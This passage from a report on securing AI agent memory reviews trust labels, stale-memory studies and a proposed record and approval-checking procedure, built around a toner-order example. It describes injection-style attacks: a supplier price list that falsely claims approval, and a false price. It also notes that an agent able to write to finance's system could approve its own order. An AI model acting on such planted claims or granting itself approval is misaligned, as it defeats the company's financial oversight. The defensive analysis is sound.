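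Some of this drawback comes from labels that spread too far. If a model reads ten documents and uses one, conservative labelling gives the answer the labels of all ten. *Sightline* (2026) calls the unnecessary labels "label creep" and estimates which inputs influenced the output. It removed significantly more of these labels than six of the seven methods it was compared with, and no attack got past the policy in its tests.

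Memory makes the problem last longer because a label has to survive in storage after the session ends. *ClawMMU* (2026) gives a memory derived from several sources the lowest authority among them, and only the owner can raise it. This prevents a summary from giving a stranger's note the authority of company policy. But *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that treating all derived content as untrusted could block much of an agent's useful work. *PerMIT* (2026) lets an untrusted stored value reach a tool once the user has seen the exact value and accepted it for that tool. This is sensible for rare, important actions, but people stop reading confirmation requests when they get them all day.

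*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related feature from the memory company Zep that links each stored skill to the runs that support it. If someone deletes one of those runs, the skill disappears from search until it is repaired. This is meant to prevent a bad lesson from staying in use after its source is deleted, but the survey doesn't measure how well it works.

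Even perfect trust labels would not stop the March toner order. FIDES's labels cover who could have written a piece of data and who may read it, but not when it was true. The $40 price and the line "approved by finance" came from the company's own records, so both would count as trusted. The harness has to check the system where finance records its approvals to find out whether the new order has been approved.

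### Refreshing values

Linking each memory to its source lets agents check the memory, but they often don't. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave models six short memories and let them look up the sources of two. One memory contained a rule against reusing a discount that had lost customers, but a newer record had withdrawn the rule. In the main run, six models checked this memory about one time in five, and 77.3% of their decisions followed the outdated rule.

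When the program used one of the two lookups on that memory, decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Showing the date of the newest source record beside each memory did not clearly change what the models checked, but an instruction to prioritize memories that limit an option under consideration raised correct decisions by 89.3 points in a related test. The scenario was artificial, and the program could identify the memory that mattered. A purchasing program has an easier task, since every order depends on a price.

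A later change can make a record invalid without mentioning it. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that leaves a team and later returns with its old records, such as an itinerary naming a hotel that the team has since replaced. The paper's system checks separately whether each record is authorised, current, relevant to the task and traceable to a source. It also looks for later events that may have made the record invalid.

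TRACE scored 18.5 to 27.5 points higher than the best alternative on indirect changes in the STALE benchmark's main comparison, such as a broken leg that ends a cycling commute, but used about 2.3 times as many tokens. In a smaller test, CUPMem, which revises old memories when new information arrives, scored 80.6% against TRACE's 58.9%, but used about four times as many tokens as TRACE. TRACE had no consistent advantage when new information explicitly replaced the old, so its extra checks are most useful when a change is only implied. The checks also became less reliable as more time passed, and TRACE's score in the smaller test fell from 73% for early cases to 43% for late ones.

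A price can be current when the agent chooses it and wrong when the order goes out. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, separate the time from the last reading to the decision, Δ_fresh, from the time between the decision and the action, Δ_act. If a fact changes at a constant average rate λ, the probability that it still holds at the time of action is

e^(−λΔ_fresh) × e^(−λΔ_act).

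Suppose a price changes once every 30 days on average, and an order waits three days for approval. A price read at the moment of decision has a probability of e^(−3/30), or about 90%, of still being correct at approval, which is the highest probability a reading at decision time can give. If the reading was already 30 days old when the decision was made, the probability is about 33%.

A proposed "decision ledger" deals with changes during the wait in three stages. The agent records each decision with its evidence, its deadline for revision and what it depends on. A search program then routes incoming news to the decisions it may affect. At the deadline, the model rereads the decision alongside that news and keeps or changes it.

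Their hardest test had 128 invented decisions, half of which should have changed. In one, an assistant chose a restaurant for the evening, and a later notice announced a power cut at a substation. The substation supplied the restaurant's district, but the notice didn't mention the district or the restaurant. The table shows how often the final decision was right for each type of information the search program used to match news to decisions. "Watch conditions" are events that a model listed in advance as reasons to reconsider.

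| Basis for routing the news | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No news delivered | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Text of the decision | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| Text and background facts | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| Text and watch conditions | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
| Perfect routing of related news | 99.2% | 70.3% | 59.4% |

The top row is 50% by construction, because a decision that receives no news doesn't change. In the other rows, Claude did well once the right news arrived, while the other two models often changed decisions that should have stood. Even with perfect routing, those two abandoned every choice whose related disruption would end before the activity began.

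This matters more outside the test, where far fewer than half of all decisions may need to change. Under the search methods in the table, Qwen3-235B kept fewer than half of the decisions that should have stood. If only 5% of decisions needed changing and the model behaved the same way, it would be right at most about 53% of the time, compared with 95% for leaving every decision alone. The real gap would probably be smaller, because every decision in the test had two related notices and most real decisions would have none. The ledger also treats every notice as true, so a false one could overturn a good decision.

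News routing is for changes that no single lookup would reveal. A toner order doesn't need it to catch a price change, because the harness can query the price again just before it sends the order.

### A record format and a reading procedure

The format and procedure below combine these findings, but nobody has tested them as a whole. The example uses the price from the March order.

| Field | What it holds | Example |
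|---|---|---|
| Content | The statement itself | Toner cartridges cost $40 each |
| Source | Where it came from, including the original if this is a copy | Supplier's price list |
| Verification status | Who checked it, and against what | Purchasing system matched it to the invoice |
| Scope | The case, amount or task it applies to | March order, 50 cartridges |
| Time observed | When someone last read it at the source | 3 March |
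| Expiry | When it needs a new reading | Once the March order has gone out |

The harness should store each record's metadata, such as its observation time and expiry, outside the text that models rewrite, because models often drop warnings when they shorten a message. Copying a record must not change its observation time, or an old price would look new each time the agent summarised it. The expiry depends on the kind of value. An approval for one purchase ends with that purchase, while a delivery address may stay valid for years.

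When the agent retrieves a record for a new task, the harness follows these steps:

1. Compare the record's scope and expiry with the new task. If either fails, keep the layout and the procedure but remove the old values.
2. Group the remaining records by source and count each group once. If the action depends on a claim that nobody has verified, check it or ask.
3. Read every changeable value that the action depends on again, at its source.
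4. Use the current policy to work out whether the action needs permission.
5. If it does, look for the permission in the system where authorised people record it. The entry must name this action and cover its amount. If there is none, stop and ask.
6. Immediately before acting, repeat step 3. If a value has changed, go back to step 4.
7. Save the result as a new record, with its own source, scope and times.

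A program should carry out these comparisons and lookups wherever it can. Nakayashiki's models had the links they needed but mostly did not use the critical one.

### The toner order again

Suppose the March record includes the line "approved by finance", and an employee now asks for another 50 cartridges. The record's price, total and approval apply only to the March order, so the harness removes them. It keeps the layout and the sequence of multiplying, comparing the total with the limit and asking if necessary. It takes the quantity from the new request.

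The harness looks up the price, which is now $58, so the total is $2,900. It reads the $2,500 limit in the current policy, so the order needs approval. Finance's system has no approval for this order, so the harness holds it until finance replies.

On Wednesday, finance approves $2,900. When the harness rechecks the unit price on Thursday, it has risen to $60, which brings the total to $3,000. The approval no longer covers the order, so the order stops a second time. Finance could avoid such delays by approving a slightly higher maximum, but that would loosen its control.

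The same procedure would stop the attack in which a supplier's price list claims that the company has standing approval for toner. The agent might still believe the claim, but step 5 checks for approval only in finance's system. This protection fails if the agent can write to that system, because it could then record the approval itself.

A false price is harder to stop. If the supplier's list shows $45 but the supplier will charge $58, a fresh lookup returns the false figure. The total is $2,250, and the order goes out without approval. Reading the list again on Thursday wouldn't help, but checking the price against a separate source, such as a signed quotation, might.
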